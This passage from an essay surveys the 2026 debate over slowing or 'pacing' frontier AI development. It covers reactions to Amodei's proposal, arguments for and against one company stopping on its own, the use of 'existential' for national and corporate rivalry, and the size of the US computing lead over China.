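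Amodei's main competitors endorsed his essay, though nobody formally signed it. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes Altman's reply that "we need to pace the frontier" and his promise to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave more cautious support.

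President Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said wouldn't happen. On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (quoted in Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). If the danger were imaginary, there would be no safety case for pacing, but Trump offered no evidence that it is. The fact that winning matters also doesn't show that both sides have to run at full speed.

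Some critics doubted Amodei because of his company's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes his warning about commercial races but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the more cynical version of this complaint. He points out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, but it doesn't settle Karpf's main question of whether the industry should police itself, since a sincere company can still write rules that suit it.

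### An accelerationist reason to slow down

Pacing could appeal even to people who want AI as soon as possible. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Venkatesh Rao, 2026) adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

Slowing AI development brings AI sooner only if haste causes setbacks that take up more time than it saves. Suppose an industry that doesn't slow down has a one-in-four chance of a disaster so frightening that governments hold AI back for 20 years. The expected delay is five years. If a two-year slowdown halves the chance of the disaster, the expected delay is 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 years, so AI arrives six months sooner on average. If the original chance of disaster were one in ten, the same slowdown would make AI arrive a year later on average.

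This case for pacing doesn't depend on existential risk, since the disaster only has to be bad enough to provoke a ban. But it gives a single company little reason to slow down, because a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals and still suffer from their mistakes. Companies are much more likely to benefit if they slow down together.

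### Should one company stop by itself?

Amodei's plan keeps Anthropic in the race until others agree to slow down. Some critics think a company that believes its product might kill everyone should stop. Alexander argued against them in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and he defines it as the view that careful companies should stop, their worried employees should quit, and worried countries should restrict AI, whatever anyone else does.

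Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sets out Alexander's argument before replying to it. Alexander's first choice is Plan A, a global pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He thinks many of the futures in which humanity survives come from Plan C, in which careful companies manage the danger without a pause. If those companies stop and their careful staff resign, he argues, only careless people will be left to carry out Plan C.

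Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes Plan C as a sequence in which careful companies widen their lead, pause when AI is about to become really dangerous, use the time to make one system safe, and release it just before a careless competitor catches up. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that this amounts to the same thing as the nationalist case for racing, because in both the good guys must get there first.

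Plan C depends on how valuable a lead is. Under Bostrom's guesses about how quickly safety research would reduce the danger once human-level AI exists, a lead of 3.6 months would cut a 50 percent risk to about 35 percent, and a lead of nine months would cut it to about 31 percent. A lead of a few months at the critical point would therefore be very valuable, but racing to extend it to nine would increase the total risk if the racing itself added more than about four percentage points. Lifland is more pessimistic and thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which no company's lead could provide.

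Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, also opposes unilateral stopping, on economic grounds. He argues that safety measures require money and time, which a company can spare only if it is ahead and has some market power. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) He is probably right that close competition leads companies to take more risks. But if careful companies keep their lead by moving faster, governments will have less time to act.

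Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A is best and that a fallback is needed. He denies that moderate forms of SURA would wreck it, and thinks they might help on balance. He expects public resignations to raise the alarm, and argues that advancing AI uses up time that everyone needs. At least one researcher, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly shortly before Amodei's essay. The resignation attracted attention, but that doesn't show whether it influenced Amodei. Employees who quit also give up a chance to make the company's systems safer, so the better choice may be different for those who make models more powerful than for those who study their dangers.

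Mowshowitz also objects on moral grounds that building something that might kill everyone looks wrong even if others will build it anyway. The expected-risk formula can't address this objection because it treats causing a death and failing to prevent one as equally bad. Someone who thinks people must not gamble with others' lives could refuse to take part even when joining lowers the total risk.

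Buterin's moral test is to ask what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. If every company that trusts itself speeds up, they all end up with less time and hardly any of them gains a lead. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the most careful companies, though he accepts that those companies might fail to agree. He and Buterin want much the same agreement but differ over what a company should do without one.

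*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats a similar argument from Anthropic, that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. This is a strong objection to a company stopping permanently, but a weaker one to the conditional pause proposed by Irving, who says Alexander attacks a strawman. A company could define such a pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than writing a definition for the whole industry, and it would lose no more of its lead than the length of the trial. If that lead were only a few months, though, even a short trial would use up much of it.

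### When "existential" means the survival of a nation or a company

Some people extend the argument about careless companies to countries, warning that China could win the AI race. Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, said repeatedly in 2025 that the country faced two existential threats: an Iranian nuclear weapon and losing the AI race to China. Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that the "single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese dominance of the technology.

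Businesses also talk about survival. In 2024 the investor Gavin Baker said that Google co-founder Larry Page had told colleagues he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. For a company, an existential threat is something that might put it out of business. That would hurt its owners and staff, but customers could buy from someone else, and humanity's potential would be intact.

A nation's survival matters far more than a company's, but losing an AI race is an existential risk in Bostrom's sense only if the effects are global and permanent. The original term carries moral weight because it refers to the loss of the entire future, and a loss of power or markets doesn't gain that weight when an official calls it "existential."

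It could transfer if a Chinese victory led to a worldwide tyranny that never ended. Suppose that China's winning would have a 20 percent chance of giving it control of the world, and that this control would have a 25 percent chance of lasting forever. The existential risk from a Chinese victory is then 5 percent. If hurrying makes the United States 20 percentage points more likely to win, it removes one percentage point of existential risk. Hurrying is worthwhile on these numbers only if it adds less than that to the danger from AI itself. (An American winner might also build a lasting tyranny, which would reduce the benefit further.)

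Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, allies and logistics also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

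People can also value their country's freedom for its own sake, whether or not its loss would be permanent. War and conquest are terrible, and a government has special duties to its citizens. But those citizens would die too if American AI killed everyone, so even a government that cares only about its own citizens has to consider the risk of going too fast.

### A lead doesn't always require more speed

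In his second essay, Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Elliot Leavy (2026) called even Amodei's slowdown "a gift to China", in an opinion piece of that title. How much the United States could slow down without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts that lead at six to nine months in models and about seven to one in computing power. Parrack puts the advantage in computing power at nine to one and thinks it makes pacing feasible, because it will matter more as AI does more of the research. Parrack also says this could fail if China pooled its chips while American companies couldn't, if export controls broke down, or if the United States lost its lead by accident.

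A country can also keep its lead by slowing its rival. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that he saw no reason to help it catch up. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. If these controls work, they let the United States go more slowly without falling behind. They also make the third step of his plan harder. China's commerce ministry criticised the essay, and Stan (2026) covered the criticism under the headline *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

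The argument for racing looks much the same in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his specialised skills within a year and mourns the loss, but reasons that other companies would continue if he slowed down: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

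Liu's reasoning may be sound for one researcher, and Amodei's for one company. Each expects the other side to continue and gives it a reason to do so. A verified agreement to slow down would change that expectation without requiring either side to trust the other's values. Even if talks fail, Lifland recommends resuming AI development slowly rather than as fast as possible.
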